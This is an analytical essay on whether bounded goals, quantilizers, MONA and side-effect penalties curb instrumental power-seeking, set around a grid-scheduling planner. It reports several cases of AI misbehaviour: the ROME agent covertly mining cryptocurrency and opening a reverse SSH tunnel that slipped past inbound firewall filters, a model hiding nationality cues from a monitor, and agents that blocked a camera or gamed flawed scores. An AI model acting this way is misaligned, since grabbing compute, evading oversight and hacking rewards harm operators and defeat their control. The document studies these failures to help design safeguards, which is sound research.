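If almost any objective favours resources and influence, training a model hard on one objective might encourage instrumental behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3, an open language model whose developers released many intermediate versions. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to, for example, mathematics problems.

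The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts. The prompts come from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), in which He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answers judged instrumental |
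|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. If each of those 16 prompts had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, as 17 prompts stopped producing them and seven started.

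The peak at step 200 is less certain than the decline. It is the highest of 13 intermediate measurements, so selection has probably inflated it somewhat. In addition, a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at that step, compared with 88% for the final version.

The prompts test only what a model writes, not what it does. In one, an AI system organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend is openly asked whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches". The six categories are evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None is simply acquiring money or energy, the resources that matter most to the loophole argument.

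Alparslan and colleagues point out that training a model to answer mathematics or programming tasks correctly gives it little direct incentive to acquire resources. This is consistent with the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which predict that an agent will take resources only when doing so helps it achieve its objective. The decline therefore counts against the broad claim that training towards almost any objective brings out such behaviour. It does not settle what would happen if the objective were, for example, to minimise the cost of running a grid, which a system could lower by influencing prices.

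### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent for software tasks, reports a case in which the agent did take resources. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred in several runs, and the training logs showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

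The agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors meant for its training. In another incident, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a system that gives an outside computer a way in. The agent was not prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

The tunnel resembles a loophole in a safety specification. Filters on incoming traffic do little to stop a connection opened from the inside, so the agent could comply with those filters and still let in traffic they were meant to block.

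The mining is weaker evidence of an instrumental incentive than it first appears. *Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. But by the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the agent had an instrumental incentive to mine only if mining could raise its reward, and the paper does not show that it could. The violations also followed no clear pattern over time, whereas mining would probably have become more frequent if training had steadily rewarded it. The agent may instead have reproduced something from its training data. The paper does not report how often the incidents occurred or compare the agent with one trained differently. It does establish that an agent can take computing power without being prompted to, and that the people training it may first learn of this from a firewall alert.

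### Resource-gaining plans and cheap shortcuts

None of these experiments tests whether resource-gaining plans contain model errors more often than modest plans with equal scores. The scores must be equal because selection alone might otherwise explain any extra errors in the resource-gaining plans.

Most of the set-ups did not allow this comparison. Wall, PushT and Metaworld contain nothing to acquire that would help with the rest of the plan. AlphaEvolve gave each search program a fixed amount of computing time, such as 100 seconds. ROME could acquire resources, but it did not submit plans with predicted effects to compare with the real ones. The PushT result for goals twice as far away comes closest to such a comparison, because plans that gain resources also tend to run longer.

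Nearly all the recorded exploits are easy shortcuts. The failing plans on Wall and Metaworld, and the functions that dipped below zero between test points, gained only a better score. The oracle trick is a borderline case, since it gained information for less than the researchers intended. Only ROME clearly gained resources, and it is doubtful that they served its objective. This count is weak evidence of how common shortcuts and resource-gaining exploits would be on a real grid, because most of the test environments had no resources to gain. Researchers also notice a shortcut most easily when they already know what a correct solution looks like.

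The shortcuts show that a planner can violate the random-hit assumption even without instrumental convergence. The conclusion of the loophole argument could therefore be true even if its first premise were false.

They also give some reason to doubt that the errors a planner finds will lie mainly among far-reaching plans. The failing plans on Cube consisted almost entirely of ordinary actions, and the single-step errors were very close to the training data. A planner need not corner a market if an easier shortcut scores as well. On the grid, the first failure seems more likely to be a schedule that counts every home battery as full than one that takes control of regional prices. A safeguard that looked only for attempts to gain influence would miss the battery error.

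The rarer kind of exploit could still be more serious. An operator who discovers that the batteries were empty can correct the world model before the next schedule. But control over prices, or a tunnel into the operator's computers, may outlast the schedule that created it and make that correction harder.

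## Does a bounded goal break the link?

An operator who worries that a planner might take control of prices could ask it to save £1 million on tomorrow's costs in one region, instead of asking for the cheapest schedule. A plan would score no higher for saving more, for saving money after tomorrow, or for anything it did outside the region. A *bounded objective* like this limits how much a plan can score, how long its outcomes count, or which part of the world counts. If shifting some battery charging saves the £1 million, cornering a market would not raise the score.

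The theorems about resources assume that the objective rewards what the resources bring, and bounding the goal is meant to make that assumption false. Whether this works depends on which limits the operator sets, because each limit removes some instrumental incentives and leaves others.

### A cap on the score

If the score is capped, all plans that reach the target score the same. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose that 3,000 ordinary passing plans and every passing far-reaching plan reach the target, and that the planner picks one of them at random. It then picks a harmful plan about 0.2% of the time, compared with 17% for a planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan. If the check catches only 70% of the harmful far-reaching plans, these figures become 0.8% and 55%.

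These risks are still two to three times as high as they would be if the plan were picked at random from all the passing plans, because the target rules out more than two thirds of the ordinary plans and none of the far-reaching ones. A more ambitious target rules out more ordinary plans and raises the risk further.

| Ordinary passing plans that meet the target | Risk if the check catches 95% | Risk if it catches 70% of far-reaching harms |
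|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 30 | 7% | 32% |
| None | 17% | 55% |

A cap therefore protects the operator only if ordinary plans can easily reach the target. An operator who demands slightly more than the best schedule on record may face most of the risk that an unbounded planner poses. The risk is lowest, at about 0.05%, when no far-reaching plan meets the target. Adding an upper limit, such as requiring savings between £1 million and £1.1 million, would not reliably rule out such plans, because a planner with plenty of resources can leave some unused.

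Turner and Tadepalli extend their counting results to agents that accept any outcome that is good enough. In one example, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the agent picks at random between the two worth at least 3. Averaged over the six ways of assigning the values, it picks an outcome from any given pair two thirds of the time. Choosing at random among all three outcomes gives the same rate, so this result, like the earlier counts, gives no reason to expect a capped planner to favour far-reaching plans more than their number alone would predict. In the table, the capped planner favours them only because they meet the target more often.

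### The certainty problem

The low figures in the table assume that the planner breaks ties at random, but there may be no ties. The wind may drop or a power station may fail, so no schedule is certain to save £1 million. A planner that scores 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, and maximises its expected score, will pick the schedule most likely to succeed. A modest schedule might have a 97% chance. One that also controls the region's flexible demand might have a 99.5% chance, because the operator can use the extra demand to respond to such problems. Extra resources can therefore raise the planner's expected score, even though savings beyond the target can't. If far-reaching plans are more likely to succeed for this reason, the planner chooses among them again, and the risk returns to 17% or 55%.

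Far-reaching plans are not necessarily more likely to succeed. Gallow found a slight bias against leaving things to chance, which matters more for a planner with an all-or-nothing target because avoiding chance is most of its objective. This bias discourages buying up demand if the result depends on how traders respond, unless the planner's world model is overconfident about such plans.

Bostrom made a similar point about an agent whose final goal is only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining errors. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent with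 no better option would keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the agent faces no penalty for checking. If each check carried a penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points, the agent would stop after two. An operator can therefore discourage endless checking by penalizing the planner for the resources it uses. This penalty works less well against gaining influence, which may take few resources and be very useful as insurance.

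### Satisficers and their helpers

Another remedy is to have the planner accept any schedule whose expected score is high enough. Such an agent is called a *satisficer*. In the LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position. So an easy way for a satisficer that can modify itself to reach its threshold is to become a maximiser and then find a plan by maximising.

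A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its goal only by becoming a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and can expect nine.

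Sally's problem is that she decides one step at a time. As other commenters note, an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance can plan to refuse the nine. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold also has no need to change. Armstrong replies that it has no reason to avoid changing either, since it is indifferent among all acceptable actions. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition does not specify.

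It also matters whether the designer caps the expected number of paperclips or the number in each outcome. With a cap on the expected number, the agent will accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. With a cap on each outcome, it rejects that gamble and makes nine. Armstrong calls this second agent a maximiser with a bounded utility function, not a satisficer. It still has a reason to keep making its nine paperclips more certain.

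A grid planner probably can't rewrite itself between schedules, but it might delegate. One commenter thinks the main danger is that a satisficer builds a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper carries on after the satisficer has met its goal. A schedule could include a step that starts an automated trading agent with instructions to buy flexible demand as cheaply as possible. If this makes the £1 million saving likely enough, the schedule is acceptable, even though the trading agent has no target at which it would stop. A planner that chooses at random among acceptable schedules would seldom pick this one if there were many others, but a planner that prefers the shortest might pick it often, because one instruction to a trading agent can replace hundreds of detailed ones.

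### A deadline

A deadline stops the endless checking, because by midnight the grid has either saved the £1 million or not, and a recount the next morning cannot change the result. The deadline has to be a fixed time. Ordering Gallow's milk-delivering AI to deliver the milk within ten minutes stops it from gathering resources afterwards to confirm the delivery, but just telling it to hurry does not.

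Deadlines also remove the incentive to make investments that pay off late. Suppose control of a region's flexible demand costs £2 million up front and saves £50,000 a day. It pays for itself after 40 days, so a planner that counts a year's savings would buy it, and one that counts only tomorrow's would not. But if the second planner can rent the same control for £30,000 a day, it gains £20,000 tomorrow, and the deadline no longer protects the market. A deadline therefore works best against power that takes a long time to build, because a planner can still profit in time from power that is available quickly and cheaply.

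A time limit on the goal also creates a problem, because the planner has no reason to preserve anything past the limit. If it counts only one day, electricity left in the batteries at midnight has no value in its plan, so its cheapest schedule will tend to run them down. It may put off maintenance for the same reason. The safety specification then needs rules about the condition in which each schedule leaves the grid, and any missing rule is a new specification gap.

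### Limits on what counts and on what the planner can touch

If a limit on scope only restricts which region's outcomes count toward the goal, the planner has no reason to improve anything outside that region for its own sake, but it can still use the rest of the world as a means. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply most directly to a planner that is indifferent to the regions it takes from. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about one small volume of space could still use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans for that volume and to defend it. A narrower objective can therefore make outside resources more attractive, because it removes reasons to leave them alone.

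Limiting what the planner can control works better. If it can set the output of power stations and the charging times of batteries but cannot make purchases, its schedule has no direct route to market control. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this limit removes the arrow from the decision to the operator's market share. Indirect routes may remain, because deciding when power stations run still affects prices. The planner might find, for example, that a small shortage at the right hour makes other firms sell their flexibility cheaply. Engineers would have to look for such routes in the world model and could miss one that the model leaves out.

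### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most developed case for combining such limits. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist largely of services that perform particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a component. For a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing long-term power would bring no benefit and would waste resources. Google's translation system aims only to translate the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not broaden that goal. A service can also have broad knowledge and still be safe, and a good translator benefits from knowing about chemistry, sport and history.

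Drexler also disputes the idea that harder optimisation is always more dangerous. A bus will never set a land speed record, because its designers have optimised it for something else. If an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalises both resource use and effects outside the task, harder optimisation should remove wasteful abilities and unwanted effects. However, a bound alone only leaves those outside effects out of the objective. Penalising them is a further step, which requires someone to list or measure them.

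This account acknowledges that a narrow goal can have a vast subgoal. It cites a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The protection therefore comes from limiting the task's time and resources as well as its subject. It is strong for translation, where the system returns a text and stops. It may be weaker for a grid schedule, which acts on a market, since Drexler names systems that maximise money in the world as a particularly difficult problem.

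Nora Ammann makes a related case for verified AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. It is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their individual differences average out. The evening demand of a million households averages out well, but the reaction of five large traders to an attempt to corner their market does not. By this criterion, a planner that deals only with power flow and household demand stays inside the domain, while one that starts to trade on a large scale leaves it. Engineers would therefore have to restrict the plans as well as choose a suitable application.

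### Deployments that expire

Ammann also defends short guarantees, citing a proposal in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. An operator can deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. In one design, the *black-box simplex architecture*, the check only has to show that, over at least two time steps, the system will stay in a condition from which a simpler backup controller can recover it. This doesn't require a proof that the advanced controller will always be safe.

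Short periods leave less time for the world model to go wrong. With one model failure in a hundred half-hour steps, the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues gives 62% for a day and 98% for an hour. Renewing a one-hour permission 24 times brings the figure back to 62% if nothing is rechecked at each renewal. The gain comes from starting each check with fresh measurements, which can reveal an error before it does much damage.

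An expiry date limits how long the planner acts, but not how far ahead its objective counts outcomes. A planner that will lose control tonight but is scored on a year of savings has an incentive to secure lasting advantages today, so the operator needs a deadline in the objective as well. Recovery is limited too, because a backup controller can restore voltage within seconds but cannot cancel a contract that the advanced controller signed or reopen a competitor that has gone out of business. A schedule with such effects would pass the recoverability test unless the engineers had included contracts and competitors in it.

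### A planner in a sealed room

The AI systems considered so far could still gain something by affecting the outside world before their deadline. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI, that could not. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI is designed to maximize only the current episode's rewards, and it can affect the outside world only after it has received them all, so outside power is useless to it. The paper presents this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

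BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. It is more likely to request such an episode when it expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proofs require BoMAI's hypotheses to include the true description of the world, which in effect means simulating the whole world many times over, and the paper calls the algorithm "not remotely tractable". The guarantee of unambitiousness also holds only in the limit, as BoMAI's model of the world becomes accurate.

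A checked planner could copy the main idea. If the operator scores each schedule on predicted savings alone before carrying it out, nothing that later happens on the grid can raise the score, so the planner has no incentive to gain influence over the world. But a schedule that corners the market may still score best, because the world model predicts that it will save the most. Sealing the room therefore breaks the link only if the operator's scoring is also bounded.

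### Approval instead of outcomes

*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is a training method that limits what an AI system learns to plan for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later on, so it can learn a strategy whose early steps make no sense to people, or one that corrupts the evaluation of its later steps. MONA instead rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The overseer looks ahead for the system and must not base the judgement on what actually happens afterwards.

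The MONA paper proves that, under Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing from preparing a deception that would benefit it only later.

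The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

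In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It called a Welsh applicant's finances sound and those of an otherwise identical English applicant precarious. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without information about nationality, and the swap did not affect its accuracy.

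The hinting may not be learned evasion, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model still hinted when the researchers once accidentally rewarded such mentions instead. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could push in two blocks and score twice. Agents that looked only one step ahead never learned to do this, and the further ahead agents looked, the more likely they were to do it. But when the approval was noisy, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. Poor oversight therefore leaves a designer with a narrower range of planning horizons at which an agent does the task well without cheating.

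The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of giving the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The MONA model then learned to hint at nationality too, because the hints helped the copy make better decisions.

That result is a serious problem for using MONA with a checked planner. The planner's score comes from running the schedule through a world model, so it reflects a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by safety, and they place letting the AI play out its plan in a simulator fifth, just ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning. Using a simulator rules out tricks that rely on features missing from it but gives up most of MONA's other benefits. To get the full benefit, engineers would have to approve steps because they understand why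 those steps help, and give no credit for predicted savings they cannot explain.

The steps also have to be small. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, and a planner that submits a whole day's schedule at once is taking one large step. Engineers would have to approve each purchase or change of output separately, and no step could be big enough to do unacceptable harm by itself. Hundreds of small battery contracts could still pass one at a time if each looked sensible to the engineers. The planner would have no incentive to plan such a sequence, but it might still produce one.

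### The work that bounded planners leave undone

Every limit on a planner's goal rules out some useful plans. A planner that counts only tomorrow's results will never propose a transmission line that takes ten years to pay for itself. A MONA system would probably not have found "Move 37", which baffled experts when AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose errors they thought people could still find and correct by other means.

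A commenter on Ammann's post about verified AI asks what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks that anyone can check in this way. Another complains that supporters discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann argues in the post that many narrow applications can together cover a wide range of work, and that securing infrastructure alone would be worth a great deal. Neither the first commenter nor Ammann gives an estimate.

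If many narrow systems together cover a wide range, the limits on each one may not limit the whole. Suppose a hundred planners each rent 1% of a region's flexible demand. Each schedule is modest, and each planner's world model may correctly predict its schedule's effect as long as the other 99 planners do nothing unusual. Together they control the market, even if no planner has information about the others, and no single check covers their combined effect.

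Drexler recognises a version of the problem in competition among services, which can favour survival, growth and the acquisition of resources even if no service has these as goals, much as an economy grows without having goals. Drexler distinguishes this from a single agent with a will of its own, and thinks deliberate collusion among many systems with different knowledge and roles would be easy to disrupt. But Drexler also warns that closely connected services might develop agent-like behaviour, and calls for research on how to avoid it.

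A participant in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how selection could produce a similar result among people and firms. Those that pursue easily measured objectives are more successful, so they gain control of a growing share of resources. Their advantage grows if narrow AI makes such objectives even easier to pursue. On the grid, operators whose planners had looser bounds might save more and displace the cautious ones. Voluntary bounds could then disappear from the market even if no planner ever broke one.

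### Bounds in code and bounds learned in training

All of this assumes that the planner has the bounded objective. An engineer can read the cap and the deadline in the code of an explicit search program, but a trained model's objective isn't written in code. Its developers choose what to reward, and the model may learn something broader that earned the same rewards. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, learned from instructions in English but became more obedient in general, which was welcome in that case. A model rewarded for a thousand one-day schedules could learn to pursue each day's target or to pursue low costs in general, and its behavior would look the same either way until it had a chance to save money beyond the deadline.

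Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. If developers give a model a lasting "character" in some other way, it may pursue multi-step tricks that its training never rewarded. The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency although its tasks did not call for it, so limiting the tasks might not have prevented it.

An operator can reduce this risk by using the trained model only to suggest schedules and having ordinary code apply the cap and the deadline when choosing among them. The code then ignores any savings beyond the bounds, whatever the model has learned to prefer. But it cannot ensure that the model suggests enough modest schedules. If nearly all the suggested schedules that meet the target are far-reaching, even a random choice among them carries most of the risk that the cap was supposed to remove.

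## Can limiting the search or penalising large effects do more?

An operator can also keep the planner's goal of saving as much money as possible but change how it chooses among plans. The planner then picks at random among good schedules, stays close to schedules people already trust, or loses points for large effects.

### Drawing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises it. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a way of drawing plans that people already consider fairly safe, such as a model of the schedules that human operators write. It ranks these plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so with a q of 10% it draws from the best tenth. It imitates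 the base distribution when q is 100% and approaches an ordinary maximiser as q shrinks.

Let D(x) be the probability that the base distribution produces plan x. The quantilizer never picks a plan outside the top fraction. It has to spread all its probability over the plans inside, so each of those becomes 1/q times likelier than before. If Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks x, then Q(x) is at most D(x)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by the true probability of harm, h(x), and adding up over all plans gives

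Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(x)h(x).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. In the notation used earlier for the random-hit assumption, a quantilizer that draws from the passing plans keeps w(x) at or below 1/q, which limits how strongly the planner can favour errors.

A quantilizer scores as high as any method with the same guarantee can, because it gives the top plans all the probability the guarantee allows. A method that raised some plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q would break the guarantee if all the harm lay in that plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. The chosen apple is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected it.

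In the example with 10,000 plans, a random draw from all the plans that pass is harmful about 0.09% of the time. With a q of 10%, the planner draws from the best 983 plans, which include all 24 far-reaching plans that pass and about 4.5 harmful plans. The table also covers the weaker check, which catches only 70% of harmful far-reaching plans.

| q | Bound | Actual risk | Bound, weaker check | Actual risk, weaker check |
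|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 4% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 17% | none | 55% |

The bound allows for the worst case, in which every harmful plan that passes also scores among the best. The bound rises quickly as q shrinks. When q is 0.1%, the quantilizer is as dangerous as a maximiser, because the top fraction contains only far-reaching plans.

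A planner that compares N proposals and submits the best has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, because the chance that any of N draws is harmful is at most N times the chance for one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this method for choosing among a language model's answers. In one of the four patterns it describes, true quality rises and then falls once selection passes a "hacking threshold", while in another it keeps rising however strong the selection. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem about catastrophic objectives came up earlier, also prove that limiting an AI's capability to the right level both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable, but it is difficult to find that level without first exceeding it.

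### Games with a flawed score

Quantilizers have done well against maximisers in simple tests. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small simulated world where one square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while up to four others were truly worth 0.9. An ordinary learning agent got stuck on the false square. A quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward and much more real reward, although its results varied more.

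In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, in three games with a deliberately flawed score. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the maximiser in all three games.

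However, only the robot with a q of 1% did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game of the three in which the theory gave any guarantee.

### What the bound takes for granted

A base distribution with a 0.09% risk would produce a harmful schedule about once every three years. Quantilizing with a q of 10% raises that to about once every seven months. To keep the quantilizer's risk within one in 10,000, the base distribution's risk must be at most one in 100,000, and someone has to establish that from past operation or by analysis.

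The bound also covers only harm, without subtracting benefits. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if we know only that the hidden effects of the demonstrated actions are acceptable on average. Large benefits may be offsetting equally large harms in that average, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Only plain imitation then has a guarantee. This problem is smaller for a grid operator who counts blackouts than for one who assumes that past operation did more good than harm.

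The base distribution is also hard to obtain. Ten years of operation provide about 3,650 daily schedules, and a planner that drew from the best 1% of them would only reuse 36 old schedules. To get new ones, engineers would train a model to write schedules as human operators do. The bound would then depend on how likely the model is to write each schedule. If operators would write a certain dangerous schedule once in a billion attempts and the model writes it once in a million, a bound calculated from the operators' rate is too low by a factor of a thousand.

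Choosing a neutral distribution instead doesn't remove the pull towards keeping options open. Alex Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats a quantilizer that draws evenly from all options as another retargetable procedure, so the counting theorems apply to it. Any restraint comes from a base distribution in which power-seeking plans are rare. MIRI similarly argues that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximiser, but a quantilizer is unlikely to if that step is rare in its base distribution.

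Repeated decisions can break the bound. Suppose human operators buy up large amounts of demand on a random 1% of days, and doing so five days in a row would bankrupt a competitor. The chance that they do this over any given five days is one in ten billion. A quantilizer with a q of 10% could make such purchases on 10% of days, which raises the chance to one in 100,000. With a q of 1%, it could make them every day. The operator can restore the original bound by having the planner rank and draw whole five-day plans, but must then know in advance how many days can combine to cause harm.

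In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a writer with a related proposal called training a quantilizer an open problem. This matters less for an explicit search program, which can draw 1,000 schedules from the base distribution and submit a random one of the best 100. A very small q is harder, because a program needs about a billion draws to find a one-in-a-billion schedule.

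### Scores that are right only nearby

A quantilizer stays near its base distribution by construction. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask more generally how far a system can move from familiar behaviour before its score stops being informative. They call a score an *r-correlated proxy* if it has correlation r with the true goal in the situations a trusted base policy encounters. In other situations, the two may differ by any amount. By their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the score does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

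One test uses a traffic simulator in which an AI controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But an AI trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

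G ≥ (1/r) · (Ĝ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

G is the new policy's improvement over the base policy on the true goal, and Ĝ is its improvement on the proxy. Each is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding score under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over everything the new policy does, of the ratio between a behaviour's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy, minus 1. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

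For a quantilizer that chooses a single plan, χ² is 1/q − 1, so the formula can show how small q may safely be. Suppose scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9. If q is 10%, the selected plans score 1.76 standard deviations above the mean on average, the subtracted term is 1.31, and the true improvement is at least 0.5. If q is 1%, the average score rises to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but the subtracted term rises to 4.34, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. The guarantee ends at a q just below 4% when r is 0.9, and at about 0.2% when r is 0.99.

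Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy. The penalty worked best when it measured the situations a policy led to as well as its actions. This table shows results on the true goal, where values nearer zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
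|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The insulin task shows why limiting changes to individual actions is not enough. The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, and a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The gradual switch to battery contracts described earlier could likewise put a grid in a state no operator has seen.

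These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true goal. An operator usually can't do that. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found another weakness in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is. The network had too little training, so some policies still went to places the base policy never visits. More training made this much rarer. Liu and colleagues' own method optimises for the worst true goal that has a correlation of r with the proxy. It did better than the earlier method in the worst case, but the operator still has to supply a value for r.

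For a safety check, r would have to describe how well the estimated risk tracks the real risk. Engineers can measure this for small voltage deviations, which happen often. If their records contain no regional blackouts, they have no data on how well the model ranks schedules by blackout risk.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

Staying close to familiar plans rules out unfamiliar plans, even harmless ones. Side-effect penalties instead allow any plan whose effects on the rest of the world are small, but those effects are hard to measure without a complete list of what matters.

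Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be ones that anybody cares about. The agent then loses points for any action that changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write it, the new objective is

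R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, a₀ is the action of doing nothing, Qᵢ is the best score the agent could later achieve on auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a grid planner has two auxiliary goals and could score 50 on each after doing nothing. A modest schedule would change these scores to 51 and 49, for a penalty of 0.02, while buying up flexible demand would raise them to 90 and 80, for a penalty of 0.7. If the penalty weight λ is £100,000, the purchase lowers the planner's score by £70,000, which outweighs an extra saving of £50,000. If λ is £20,000, the deduction is only £14,000, so the planner still buys up the demand.

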